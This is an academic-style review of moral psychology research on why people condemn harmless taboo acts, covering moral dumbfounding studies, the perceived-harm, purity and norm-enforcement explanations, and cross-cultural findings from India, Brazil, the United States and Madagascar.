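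Adults can also teach children to condemn harmless acts more seriously than a wrong move in a game. Rottman and colleagues (2017) described unfamiliar acts with no apparent victim to seven-year-olds. The children were more likely to call an act wrong after hearing an adult describe it as disgusting or infuriating, but making them feel disgusted did not have this effect. They didn't need past examples of harm to condemn the act, although some may have assumed that an adult would be upset only if the act were dangerous.

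A defender of overgeneralization can reply that most of the rules that matter in early childhood do protect somebody. Children may conclude from these rules that breaking any rule is bad, and apply this to rules that protect nobody. If so, children whose nursery has mostly protective rules should enforce a new, arbitrary rule more eagerly than children whose nursery has many pointless ones. The norm-enforcement view predicts no difference, as long as the adults in both nurseries take their rules equally seriously.

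The two views are harder to separate for incest, which is often harmful and which almost every society forbids. A researcher could describe an island where brothers and sisters commonly marry, with no ill effects and no rule against it, and ask people to judge an islander who marries a sibling. If people condemn incest to enforce a norm, they should be more lenient towards the islander than towards Julie and Mark, as Kelly and colleagues' participants were towards funeral cannibalism abroad. If they have overgeneralized a rule about harm, they should condemn the islander almost as much as Julie and Mark, because the act resembles harmful incest just as closely.

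## Do people condemn harmless acts without reasons? The moral dumbfounding experiments

Each of the four explanations is a proposal about what leads people to condemn Julie and Mark. But when an interviewer asks people why they condemn the pair and rebuts each reason they give, many end up saying they can't explain it and just know it's wrong. Psychologists have argued for more than two decades about whether these people have no reason or have one they fail to state.

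### The original interviews

Björklund and colleagues interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia and gave each of them five tasks. Two used the story about Julie and Mark and the one about Jennifer, who eats part of a donated body. A third used a dilemma in which a man called Heinz steals a drug to save his wife. The researchers expected this dilemma to encourage reasoning and used it for comparison. In the other two tasks, the interviewer invited students to drink juice into which he had dipped a sterilized cockroach, and to sign a paper selling him their soul for two dollars. The paper included a note that the contract wasn't binding.

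The interviewer argued against whatever the students answered. If they said the siblings would suffer, he replied that no harm was done, and if they called the act disgusting, he replied that this didn't make it wrong. At the start, 20% thought it was OK for Julie and Mark to have sex, and by the end 32% did, a difference of three or four people. Many of the others dropped one argument after another, frowned, and resorted to what the researchers called unsupported declarations, such as "It's just wrong to do that!"

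The researchers defined a morally dumbfounded person as both stubborn and puzzled, but not all the students were puzzled. Haidt told Sommers (2005) in an interview that some people were flustered, while others seemed "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said they couldn't explain their judgment.

In 2001, Haidt used these interviews to support his social intuitionist model. On this model, a moral verdict usually begins as an intuition, a sudden sense that something is good or bad that comes without awareness of weighing evidence. Reasoning mostly comes later, when people want to justify the verdict to others. Dumbfounding seemed to fit the model because people kept their verdicts even after their reasons failed, which would be surprising if the verdicts rested on those reasons. Haidt thought that a flash of revulsion had produced the verdict and that arguments about harm did not remove the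 revulsion.

This inference assumes that the students accepted the interviewer's rebuttals and had no other reasons, but the interviews didn't establish either. The 68% who still disapproved at the end are therefore an upper limit on dumbfounding, since they may include students who privately still had a reason.

The study appeared as a departmental report at Lund University and never went through peer review. Haidt and Matthew Hersh reported in 2001 that between 7% and 60% of people were dumbfounded, depending on the story and their politics. But McHugh (2018) still complained in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!* that the direct evidence for such an influential idea came from a single small study.

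### Whether people believe the story

Royzman and colleagues use the example of an office worker called Cassie to show what real dumbfounding would require. Cassie turns down a can of tuna from a colleague because it has no dolphin-free label. He explains that dolphins don't associate with this kind of tuna, so the can must be dolphin-free. If she still refuses, she is being unreasonable only if she believes him and has no other objection, such as a rule against accepting gifts from colleagues. The researchers' three studies checked whether people who judged Julie and Mark met both conditions.

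In the first study, 24 students read the story and rated how believable they found four claims about it, from 0 to 100. Most believed that the siblings would keep their secret (an average rating of 83). They were more doubtful that the siblings would never have sex again (37), that their relationship wouldn't suffer (25), and that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one claim at 40 or lower, and 16 rated at least one at 10 or lower.

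The researchers didn't ask whether the siblings had done wrong, so the students weren't defending a verdict they had already given. But the claim that the sex had no bad consequences is so strong that a reader who expects only some awkwardness the next morning should reject it. The study also had no comparison story, such as one about two old friends who sleep together once. Readers might be almost as doubtful that this would have no bad consequences, though few people would call it immoral.

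The second study tested whether an interviewer could remove these doubts. Of 28 students, 21 said that what the siblings did was not OK. They could choose from a printed list of five reasons:

- it will harm the siblings emotionally or psychologically
- it will harm people close to them
- it could have harmed the siblings emotionally or psychologically
- it could have harmed people close to them
- inbreeding is dangerous

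Students could also add their own reasons, or choose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. The interviewer then listed the siblings' precautions, insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, and asked the students again for their verdict and reasons.

Two students had already declared that they had no strong reason, so only 19 heard the counterargument. None of those 19 changed their verdict. The average number of listed reasons fell from 2.0 to 0.3. In all, 15 of the 21 students declared at some point that they had no strong reason, so most were dumbfounded by the standard of the original interviews. But when the interviewer asked whether they could believe there would be no bad consequences, all 21 said no, and 19 also couldn't believe the relationship would be unaffected.

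Students mostly stopped saying that the sex could have done harm, but they also dropped reasons that the counterargument didn't address. Ten had said that incest breaks a rule or is wrong in itself, which doesn't depend on harm, and seven of those ten then declared that they had no strong reason.

The interviewer pointed out the conflict to 17 students, who all agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons about harm. About a third couldn't explain why they had withdrawn them. Most of the others said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm would occur. Royzman and colleagues say that declaring one has no reason is like making a false confession.

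This is strong evidence that people who say they have no reason may have several. It is weaker evidence that doubts about the story made them condemn the siblings, because five of the seven students who approved also couldn't believe that there would be no bad consequences. Only one of those seven expected the siblings' relationship to suffer, so that belief distinguished students who condemned the siblings from those who approved much better. The students' explanations also need some caution, because the easiest response when an interviewer points out a contradiction is to say that the earlier answer was a mistake.

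### One student in 53

The third study tried to count the people who really had no reason. In the first of three surveys, about two thirds of 53 students said that the sex between Julie and Mark was not OK. Four weeks later, the students chose between the principle that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone and the principle that it is wrong even if it harms nobody. They also answered the two questions about whether they could believe that the siblings' relationship would be unaffected and that there would be no bad consequences.

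Royzman and colleagues counted students as lacking a reason only if they chose the first principle and believed both claims. Of the 53 students, 14 met this standard, and 10 of those had said the sex was OK. The researchers interviewed the other four. One woman changed her verdict, and another decided breaking a norm can be wrong without harm. One man explained he had only been reporting what society thinks. The other man admitted that his answers conflicted but didn't change them. The researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, or about 2%.

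This figure is so low partly because 39 of the 53 students had a possible reason and so couldn't count as dumbfounded. Of the 14 without a reason, 4 still condemned what the siblings did before the interviews, but this group is too small to reliably estimate how often people condemn the act without a reason.

In the same study, students who doubted that the siblings' relationship would be unaffected were much more likely to condemn them. Disgust also predicted condemnation, but not reliably once the researchers accounted for these doubts. However, the students reported their disgust six weeks after giving their verdict, and the questions were about gagging, nausea and loss of appetite. Someone can find incest revolting without feeling sick, so these questions may have missed much of what Haidt meant by revulsion.

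### Risk and disgust

Readers can believe the whole story and still think that Julie and Mark took a reckless risk. To test whether people condemn the act for this reason, Stanley and colleagues asked 238 Americans how likely it was that the act could have caused harm, and then how wrong it was. They made Julie and Mark first cousins so that fewer people would choose the harshest rating. Perceived risk correlated with ratings of wrongness at 0.64 in this story and 0.42 in the story about Jennifer.

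In their next two experiments, they also asked people how disgusted they had felt while reading. The first used the same two stories and the second used four new ones.

| Story | Correlation between risk and wrongness | Correlation between disgust and wrongness |
|---|---|---|
| Cousins have sex (Julie and Mark) | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| A research assistant eats human flesh (Jennifer) | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| A man has a sexual encounter with his grandmother | 0.54 | 0.62 |
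| A hiker has sex with a dead coyote | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Adult siblings touch each other sexually | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Adult siblings kiss passionately | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Disgust was more closely related to wrongness than risk was in every story except the one about the coyote. Because people who saw more risk also tended to feel more disgust, part of each correlation may come from the other. We can estimate how much from the published figures. In the cousins story, where risk and disgust had a correlation of 0.66, the correlation between risk and wrongness would be only about 0.18 among people who felt equally disgusted. The correlation between disgust and wrongness would still be about 0.67 among people who saw equal risk. For the coyote story, the corresponding figures are 0.49 for risk and 0.36 for disgust.

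Stanley and colleagues argue that earlier links between disgust and condemnation might have been due to risk. Their own data on the cousins better fit the opposite suggestion, that the link between risk and condemnation is due to disgust. But people often say "disgusted" to mean that they disapprove, so the question about disgust may have been close to asking a second time whether they condemned the act. That could also explain why disgust predicted condemnation so much better here than in Royzman's third study, which asked about nausea.

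Correlations can't show which of these judgments causes the others, so the last experiment varied what its 636 participants thought about. Everyone read one of the two original stories. Half then read three ways the act could have done harm. In the cousins' story, the contraception could have failed, sex could have damaged their relationship, or friends and family could have found out. The other half read three harmless ways events could have gone differently, such as a holiday in Switzerland. People who had read about the harms rated the cousins' behaviour 5.04 out of 7 for wrongness on average, compared with 4.57 for the others. For Jennifer, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11.

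These differences are small (*d* = 0.23 and 0.29), but they are good evidence that thinking about possible harm can make people harsher. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the condemnation depends on risk when nobody mentions it. People who read about harmless changes to Jennifer's story still rated her behaviour close to the top of the scale, and we don't know whether they were thinking about disease or discovery.

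### Dumbfounding without an interviewer

If people say they have no reason only because an interviewer presses them, they should stop saying it when the interviewer is absent. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, first repeated the interviews and then moved the task to a computer. Participants read counterarguments and reached what the researchers call the critical slide. For Julie and Mark, it states that their behaviour did not harm anyone, asks how there can be anything wrong with it, and offers three answers:

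- There is nothing wrong.
- It's wrong, but I can't think of a reason.
- It's wrong, and I can provide a valid reason.

People who give the second answer count as dumbfounded. By this measure, 20% of a student sample and 16% of an online sample were dumbfounded in the two final studies. When the researchers also counted unsupported declarations in people's written reasons as dumbfounding, the rates rose to 32% and 24%.

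McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, then used the critical slide to challenge Royzman's estimate. They objected that people can agree with a reason that had nothing to do with their decision. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When his friend John adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded, Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!", but he had already decided not to go. Similarly, someone who ticks a box expressing doubt about Julie and Mark's future may have condemned them for some other reason.

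In the 2020 studies, the researchers therefore asked people to write down their reasons right after judging the story. They attributed a verdict to harm or to a norm only if the person both wrote down that kind of reason and endorsed it in a separate question. They counted a bare declaration such as "it's just wrong" as stating a norm, which made dumbfounding harder to find.

The second and third studies also asked participants about risky activities in general, boxing, and contact sports such as rugby, because someone who condemns incest on the grounds that it might do harm should also object to other activities that might. The researchers counted harm as a participant's reason for condemning incest only if the participant also condemned these activities.

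| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 110 | 111 | 502 |
| Dumbfounded, out of everyone | 20 (18%) | 21 (19%) | 88 (18%) |
| Dumbfounded, leaving out people who endorsed a reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Dumbfounded, leaving out only people who also wrote it down | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
| Dumbfounded, with the added test for harm | not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

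With Royzman's criteria, dumbfounding disappeared in the first study and was uncommon in the other two. With the new criteria, between 14% and 20% of the remaining people were dumbfounded.

McHugh and colleagues defend their criteria by looking at people who said there was nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour. These people didn't condemn it, so excluding them for having a reason to condemn it is a mistake, which the researchers call a false exclusion. Royzman's criteria falsely excluded between 53% and 56% of them, while the new criteria excluded between 3% and 8%.

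This comparison is less decisive than it looks. The people falsely excluded all approved of the act, so they couldn't have been dumbfounded, and leaving them out hid no cases of dumbfounding. A rule that requires two or three signs of a reason will also exclude fewer people of every kind than a rule that requires one. In the third study, Royzman's criteria excluded 66 of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong (53%), but they also excluded 352 of the other 377 (93%). So people who condemned the siblings were much more likely to endorse a reason for doing so. Endorsing a reason doesn't guarantee that it produced the verdict, but it could have done so for many of those 352.

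The questions about boxing are also a doubtful test, because few people believe that every risky activity is wrong. Someone can accept boxing because the fighters train for it and think the sport worth the danger, but see nothing in incest that is worth the risk. Only one of the 111 people in the second study wrote down a general principle against risking harm, endorsed it and applied it consistently, but McHugh and colleagues allow that people may have more specific principles about harm.

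Their argument about social pressure is stronger. Nobody was arguing with the participants in person, and nearly a fifth still said that they couldn't think of a reason. The interviews in Royzman's third study also put pressure on students to be consistent. Apparent cases of dumbfounding fell from four before the interviews to one afterwards, and some of that decline may have come from this pressure.

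However, the critical slide also discourages people from giving reasons. It includes a statement that nobody was harmed, just before the request for a "valid" reason. In the third study, 36 of the 88 people who couldn't think of a reason had earlier written down one that they also endorsed, though some of these were unsupported declarations. Like the students in Royzman's interviews, they may have decided that their reason no longer counted.

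### Having a reason and being able to state it

Most English speakers can tell that "a red big house" sounds wrong because they follow a rule about the order of adjectives, even though they can't state it. Similarly, a sense that Julie and Mark took a foolish risk might guide someone's verdict even if they can't put it into words. Stanley and colleagues suggest that people also lack practice at discussing taboos.

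Doing a second mental task at the same time can also make people give fewer reasons, as McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) predicted and found in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*. The distraction presumably doesn't remove whatever made someone condemn the act, so at least some failures to give a reason are probably failures to retrieve or express one. In his thesis, however, McHugh judged that seven studies of this and other explanations had produced weak evidence.

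The opposite error is to assume that every reason people state caused their verdict. Pat's remark about the crowd is a harmless example. Researchers can find out what a verdict depends on by removing a possible reason and seeing whether the verdict changes. The original interviewer tried to do this by arguing with the students. But if they were like Royzman's students, who still doubted the story after they stopped mentioning their doubts, his arguments didn't remove their belief in harm.

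Researchers also disagree about what counts as a reason. When six of Royzman's students said things like "it's immoral", he and his colleagues asked them to elaborate, and all six explained that incest breaks a rule and that this was incest. This is a valid argument, and it may be how the students reached their verdict. But McHugh and colleagues reply that stating an intuition isn't the same as giving a reason for it. A sceptic who asks what is wrong with protected sex between consenting siblings wants to know why the rule applies here. Some of these students may therefore have been dumbfounded, but only if citing the rule doesn't count as giving a reason.

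The cockroach task depends on the same choice. The original researchers thought a student was clearly dumbfounded if he wouldn't drink the juice after hearing that the insect was sterile. Royzman and colleagues answer that drinking it would be unpleasant, which is a perfectly good reason to refuse. For a moral verdict, the parallel reason would be that an act is disgusting. People who accept that as a moral objection can give the interviewer a reason, even though he won't accept it.

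People can also be dumbfounded by acts that do obvious harm. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the critical slide with a dilemma in which someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. In the Indian sample, 26% said that this was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason, compared with 18% for Julie and Mark. The man's death is an obvious reason, so the 26% may have meant that they couldn't answer the argument about saving five lives. If so, some of those who say they have no reason to condemn incest may also mean only that they can't answer the arguments against their view.

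### What the experiments offer each view

Supporters of the perceived-harm view can point out that many students in Royzman's studies didn't believe the act was harmless, and they can cite the effect of Stanley's reminders about possible harm. They can also explain why so many people still condemn the siblings after hearing the counterarguments, since these didn't convince them. But Royzman and colleagues concede that many of their students may have inferred the harm because they already thought the act wrong. Those students still wouldn't be dumbfounded, because someone who sincerely expects harm has a reason to disapprove, wherever the expectation came from. But it would be a serious problem for the perceived-harm view, which requires the expectation of harm to produce the verdict.

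The four-week gap in the third study reduces the chance that students invented doubts to match a verdict they had just given, and students who cared more about being consistent were no more likely to have doubts. But the gap can't rule out a common cause. A student who is repelled by incest will probably still be repelled four weeks later, and that feeling could lead to both a harsh verdict and a pessimistic prediction.

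Dumbfounding once looked like the best evidence for the purity view, because people seemed to be left with nothing but disgust. The strong correlations between disgust and judgments of wrongness in Stanley's experiments still support that view, if people meant more by "disgusted" than that they disapproved. But the view is hard to reconcile with the claim that these people have no reasons. If purity is a moral concern in its own right, as Haidt later argued, anyone who shares it has a reason to condemn Julie and Mark. The interviewer in the original study dismissed that reason in advance.

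The best evidence for norm enforcement comes from people who appealed to the rule itself. Ten of the 21 disapproving students in Royzman's second study did so, and in the third study 42% chose the principle that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody. Students who had made unsupported declarations such as "it's just wrong" in the first survey were more likely to choose that principle four weeks later, which suggests that these declarations expressed a stable opinion about rules.

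Royzman and colleagues also gave 26 students the story about the woman who cleans her bathroom with an old flag. Only 27% called this harmless act wrong, and they readily explained that the flag stands for the nation's history and deserves respect. Only 4% of the students thought the woman should be punished, although Sripada and Stich's model predicts that people who have acquired a norm will want to punish those who break it.

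The overgeneralization view can easily account for people who believe the story and can't find a reason for their judgment, because someone can learn that an act is wrong without learning why. Perhaps 14% to 20% of the people left after McHugh's exclusions fit this description, but the critical slide alone can't distinguish them from people who had a reason and couldn't express it, or from people who were enforcing a norm.

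A less noticed result of Royzman's third study may support the view more. Some students thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it causes no harm. When the researchers asked them why, about 71% appealed to consequences for people in general. These students were willing to apply a rule meant to prevent harm even where they granted that there was none. Some may have extended the rule without thinking, while others may have believed that it protects people only if nobody makes exceptions. A passenger could defend stopping at the red light at four in the morning in the same way.

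## How condemnation of harmless acts varies across cultures and classes

In Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India, many people think it is seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish, while most Americans see nothing wrong with it. The two groups may have different moral concerns, in which case morality is about more than harm. Or people in Bhubaneswar may believe that a widow's eating fish leads to serious harm, in which case both groups may object to harm and disagree only about whether eating the fish causes it.

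For *Culture and moral development*, Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987) interviewed adults and children aged 5 to 13 from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, and from Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood of Chicago. Some of the 39 stories used in the interviews described acts that people in both places object to, such as ignoring an accident victim or cutting in line. Others involved local rules, such as one forbidding an eldest son to have his hair cut the day after his father's death.

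All the Indian groups treated rules about food, clothing and the roles of men and women as binding on everyone and impossible to change, while the Americans regarded some of them as conventions. The Indians also rated many breaches of these rules as more serious than acts that hurt somebody. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a convention, a direct challenge to Turiel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shweder and Haidt later argued that Turiel's definition of morality "does not travel well".

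Shweder went on to describe three moral codes, which cultures develop to different degrees:

- The ethics of autonomy treats a person as an individual with preferences. Its rules protect people's choices and interests, so it covers harm, rights and justice.
- The ethics of community treats a person as the holder of a role in a family, caste or other group. It requires duty, respect and obedience.
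- The ethics of divinity treats a person as a spiritual being who should stay pure. It condemns degrading acts even if they hurt nobody, as the food and sex rules in Leviticus do.

Shweder thought that Western scholars had mistaken the ethics of autonomy for the whole of morality. The ethics of community resembles norm enforcement but differs from it, because someone who thinks a widow owes loyalty to her husband has a reason beyond the rule itself.

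### What people believe about the dead

Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same book, *The Emergence of Morality in Young Children*. They pointed out that people in Bhubaneswar believe fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans also think it is wrong to hurt one's husband, but they don't think that fish has this effect or that a dead man can take offence. Similarly, two people who both object to killing may disagree about abortion because only one of them thinks an embryo is somebody who can be killed.

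This reply shows that people can reach different verdicts without having different values. But the verdict may have come before the belief about the spirit, rather than from it. An interviewer could try to test this by describing a widow whose husband told her on his deathbed to eat whatever she liked. If people condemned her just as much, they would need an objection other than his feelings.

Turiel and his colleagues also noticed that the Americans in Shweder's study gave fewer conventional answers than the Americans in their own studies usually did. The questions may have discouraged such answers in both countries.

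Wainryb, another psychologist in Turiel's tradition, objects in *Moral Development in Culture* to speaking of what a culture condemns at all. In a later study that Shweder co-wrote, women in Bhubaneswar complained loudly about their lives and carried out their duties slowly and reluctantly. Shweder and his co-author thought the women still upheld the moral order, but Wainryb suspects that cultural psychologists mistake real opposition for grumbling. She adds that people with little power often comply with rules they consider unjust. The rule about fish harms the widow, and her answer to an interviewer may depend on what she risks by disagreeing.

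### Three cities and two social classes

Haidt and colleagues wrote their stories about the dog, the flag and the other offensive acts to answer Turiel's objections. They asked every participant whether anyone was hurt. They also included some of Turiel's own examples to check that their questions reproduced his usual results with Americans.

They interviewed 360 people in three cities: Recife, in the poor northeast of Brazil; Porto Alegre, in the wealthier and more European south; and Philadelphia. In each city they interviewed 30 richer and 30 poorer adults aged 19 to 26, and the same numbers of children aged 10 to 12. The richer adults were all university students. They recruited the poorer adults outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia, in a night-school class in Recife, and among the maids, gardeners and other manual workers in students' homes in Porto Alegre.

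To learn whether people thought an act was wrong everywhere, the interviewer described one country where people often did it and another where they never did, and asked whether both customs were OK. The table gives the percentage of adults who said one of the customs was bad.

| Act | Recife, poorer | Recife, students | Porto Alegre, poorer | Porto Alegre, students | Philadelphia, poorer | Philadelphia, students |
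|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a bathroom with the flag | 50 | 24 | 67 | 13 | 50 | 3 |
| Breaking a promise to a dead mother | 87 | 28 | 53 | 23 | 40 | 20 |
| Eating the family dog | 60 | 13 | 60 | 17 | 57 | 7 |
| Brother and sister kissing | 67 | 20 | 53 | 33 | 80 | 17 |
| Sex with a dead chicken | 87 | 43 | 87 | 57 | 87 | 23 |
| Average | 70 | 26 | 64 | 29 | 63 | 14 |
| Average when the person called the act harmless but offensive | 76 | 33 | 79 | 28 | 60 | 10 |

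Across all the adults, 64% thought someone should stop or punish the man with the chicken, and 64% thought the same about the siblings. The figures were 45% for the family that ate its dog, 34% for the flag and 20% for the promise. In Philadelphia, 80% of the poorer adults thought someone should stop or punish the family that ate its dog, compared with 10% of the students at the nearby university.

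People condemned more acts when the interviewer asked only whether an act was at all wrong. Poorer adults in Recife said yes for 91% of the stories, and even the Philadelphia students, the most permissive group, said yes for 40%.

The children were harsher. The next table averages the answers to all the offensive stories. The school board had banned the kissing story, so the poorer Philadelphia children instead heard about a boy who makes himself vomit to eat more candy.

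| Group | Children: wrong everywhere | Children: stop or punish | Adults: stop or punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 93% | 97% | 63% |
| Recife, richer | 82% | 85% | 35% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 86% | 58% | 57% |
| Porto Alegre, richer | 58% | 42% | 34% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, richer | 25% | 34% | 19% |

On his website, Haidt summarizes the main finding as much greater variation between classes than between Brazil and the United States. This describes the adults better than the children. On average, poorer adults said that 66% of the acts were wrong everywhere, compared with 23% for students, while the averages were 47% in Brazil and 39% in the United States. Among children, the gap between countries was about as large as the gap between classes. The averages were 84% for poorer children and 55% for richer ones, and 80% in Brazil and 49% in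 the United States. Within Brazil, children in Recife favored punishment far more than those in Porto Alegre.

It isn't clear which aspect of class matters. In Philadelphia, all the richer participants were white and all the poorer ones were Black, and the two groups also differed in religion. Race can't be the whole explanation, because all the participants in Porto Alegre were white and the classes there still disagreed sharply. The adults' education may matter more. University students get a lot of practice at accepting the premises of an unlikely story and giving reasons for their judgments about it. Haidt and colleagues suggest that their students may have been extreme cases, whose morality would broaden after they left college.

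The class difference also appears outside these three cities. *Moral reasoning among children in India* describes interviews with 144 children. Those from richer families appealed to the ethics of autonomy more than those from poorer families did. Even the younger children gave reasons based on divinity.

### Whether asking about harm was enough

Seeing more victims doesn't seem to explain why poorer adults condemned more acts. They named some kind of harm in 42% of the stories on average, compared with 35% for the students, a difference that could easily be due to chance, whereas condemnation differed nearly threefold. The gap between the classes also remained when Haidt and colleagues counted only the acts that a person had called both harmless and offensive, as the last row of the first table shows.

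This is the study's best evidence against the perceived-harm view, but the control can miss some perceived harms. Someone who thinks that eating dogs makes people callous, or that God will punish a neighbourhood that tolerates incest, could truthfully answer that nobody was hurt. The control also entirely excluded about 46 of the 180 adults from the comparison, because they hadn't called any act both harmless and offensive.

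Even so, Turiel's side has to explain why the harms people mentioned hardly varied with class if the harms they didn't mention varied enough to triple the rate of condemnation. To settle the matter, interviewers would have to learn the local beliefs beforehand and ask about each one, for example whether the mother's spirit knows her son hasn't come. They could then compare people in different classes who believe the same things.

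Haidt and colleagues also argued against harm as the explanation by comparing people's verdicts with their other answers. In seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, people's answers about whether an act would bother them matched their verdicts on whether it was wrong everywhere 70% of the time, but their answers about whether it had a victim matched only 56% of the time. In the four most permissive groups, the answers about victims matched more often than the answers about being bothered (66% against 55%). The researchers inferred that feelings predict the judgments of people who condemn harmless acts better than harm does.

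Much of the 14-point gap between how often being bothered and seeing a victim matched condemnation may come from how common each answer was. The seven groups condemned about three quarters of the acts, were bothered by about two thirds of them and saw a victim in about 40%. If these answers were unrelated, being bothered would still match condemnation in about 59% of cases (0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.33), and seeing a victim would match it in 45% (0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60), which is also a 14-point gap. Both of the real figures are about 11 points above these chance levels, so feelings and perceived harm may have predicted condemnation about equally well.

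The evidence for the purity view is mixed. Only 12% of the adults' explanations mentioned disgust, sin, human dignity or the natural order, and these were the most common kind of reason only for the chicken story. The Philadelphia students said 65% of the acts would bother them, slightly more than the poorer adults in Recife (61%), but they called only 14% of the acts wrong everywhere. If revulsion leads to condemnation, it does so only in people who accept it as a reason to condemn. Haidt and colleagues think the students had learned not to accept it as one.

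Norm enforcement explains more of what the poorer adults said. They appealed to respect, duty or the requirements of a role in about 31% of their explanations, and simply restated the rule in another 16%, as in "because you're not supposed to cut up the flag". For the students, the figures were 18% and 5%. The poorer children in Recife were also strict about rules that involve neither disgust nor disrespect for anything sacred. Of them, 80% thought eating with one's hands was wrong everywhere, and 87% thought the same of going to school without the required uniform. Some may have been trying to look like good children, though the researchers had anticipated this and began each child's interview by explaining that some foreign customs are fine.

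The children condemned far more acts than the adults did but named victims about as often, which is also evidence against perceived harm as the explanation for condemnation. Children would answer this way if they had learned a rule without its exceptions, or if they cared about rules for their own sake.

One result fits the overgeneralization view better than the answers about being bothered did. Slightly more adults said that breaking the promise was wrong everywhere than said so about eating the dog (42% against 36%). Among the poorer adults in Recife, 87% said this about the promise. A promise to a mother may therefore still be binding after her death, at least for people who take family duty seriously, though they may be honouring the duty for its own sake.

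### Dumbfounding in China, India and the Middle East

Until recently, researchers had looked for dumbfounding only in Western countries. McHugh and colleagues gave three other groups their computer task, which lets people say that an act is wrong but that they can't think of a reason. The Chinese group was 165 students at one university, 123 of whom read only the cannibalism story. The Indian group was 181 university graduates. The third group was 253 people, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, and about two thirds of them were Muslim. The researchers thought incest and cannibalism might offend this group, so they used the 1993 stories about the dog and the promise instead.

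| Story | China | India | Middle East, North Africa and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julie and Mark have sex | 17% | 18% | not asked |
| Jennifer eats human flesh | 36% | 24% | not asked |
| A family eats its dog | not asked | not asked | 19% |
| A son breaks his promise | not asked | not asked | 10% |
| Heinz steals a drug | 19% | 11% | 14% |
| Someone pushes a man off a bridge to save five | 21% | 26% | 23% |

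The table shows what percentage of those who answered said they had no reason. About half of the Indians, and half of the Chinese students who read all four stories, gave this answer at least once.

The rates for incest are close to the 18% that McHugh and his colleagues found in their largest earlier study. But in that study only a quarter of the participants said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, compared with 40% of the Indians and 45% of the 42 Chinese students. This should surprise anyone who expects Asian participants to be stricter about purity or family roles. The Indians read the stories in English, and people may judge less severely in a foreign language. They were also all graduates, and the 1993 interviews suggest that educated people in different countries are unusually alike.

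McHugh and his colleagues see the results as support for their theory that people learn moral categories by practice, which predicts dumbfounding in every population and for many kinds of act. The results fit that prediction, but this is a weak test of the theory. If the wording of the task discourages people from giving reasons, it presumably does so in both Luoyang and Limerick. Nobody asked the participants whether they expected harm, so these rates don't show what motivated their judgments.

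The third group's initial ratings are more informative about particular norms. Of those who rated the dog story, 75% said the family had acted wrongly, while only 33% said so about the son who broke his promise. Recife's poorer adults ranked the acts the other way, more often calling the broken promise wrong everywhere. A general tendency to be strict can't explain why two groups rank the same acts differently, but local norms could, as could local beliefs about what the dead know or how dog meat affects people.

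### Incest as a calamity in Madagascar

The anthropologists Rita Astuti and Maurice Bloch have lived for long periods in villages in three regions of Madagascar, where people expect incest to cause disasters such as failed crops, overturned canoes and babies born with horns on their heads. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (2015), they explain that the usual verb for committing incest literally means to cause a calamity. Villagers believe the disaster will strike even if the couple didn't know they were related, and that it will harm people who did nothing.

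When the anthropologists asked how incest causes such things, people gave many answers, but none satisfied anyone, including the people who gave them. Astuti and Bloch describe these people as dumbfounded. They propose that a question about incest makes people think beyond one couple, to what would remain of kinship and society if incest were allowed. They suspect that Haidt's American students, when asked about Julie and Mark, were also wondering what kind of place permits brothers and sisters to have sex.

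Sousa and Swiney (2016), in *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar*, reply that these villagers have a good reason to condemn incest, because they believe it causes catastrophes. If Haidt's interviewer told them that Julie and Mark had used contraception, they could answer that the crops would fail anyway. They can't explain how incest would cause this, but people can seldom explain such connections. Most of us don't know how smoking causes cancer, yet we can still object to smoking because it does. Sousa and Swiney also doubt the comparison with the American students, who don't expect incest to cause calamity and for whom kinship is much less important.

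Their reply is convincing about dumbfounding, because a person who can't explain how an act causes harm still has a reason to condemn it. On this reading, Madagascar is a clear example of perceived harm, since people there see victims that an American interviewer would never think to rule out.

But the belief in calamity may itself depend on the taboo. When a couple are distant relatives, people often discover the incest only because a misfortune has occurred, and they judge how serious the incest was by how much damage followed. If nothing bad happens, nobody looks for incest, so harmless cases don't count against the belief. The belief can therefore hardly have come from an unbiased record of what incest does.

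An ethnographer cited by Sousa and Swiney reports that the Karembola, in the south of the island, expect incest to bring the same disasters but also think a sacrifice can turn its power into a blessing. Their attitude to incest is correspondingly ambiguous. This is consistent with the condemnation depending on the perceived danger, though one description of one group is weak evidence.

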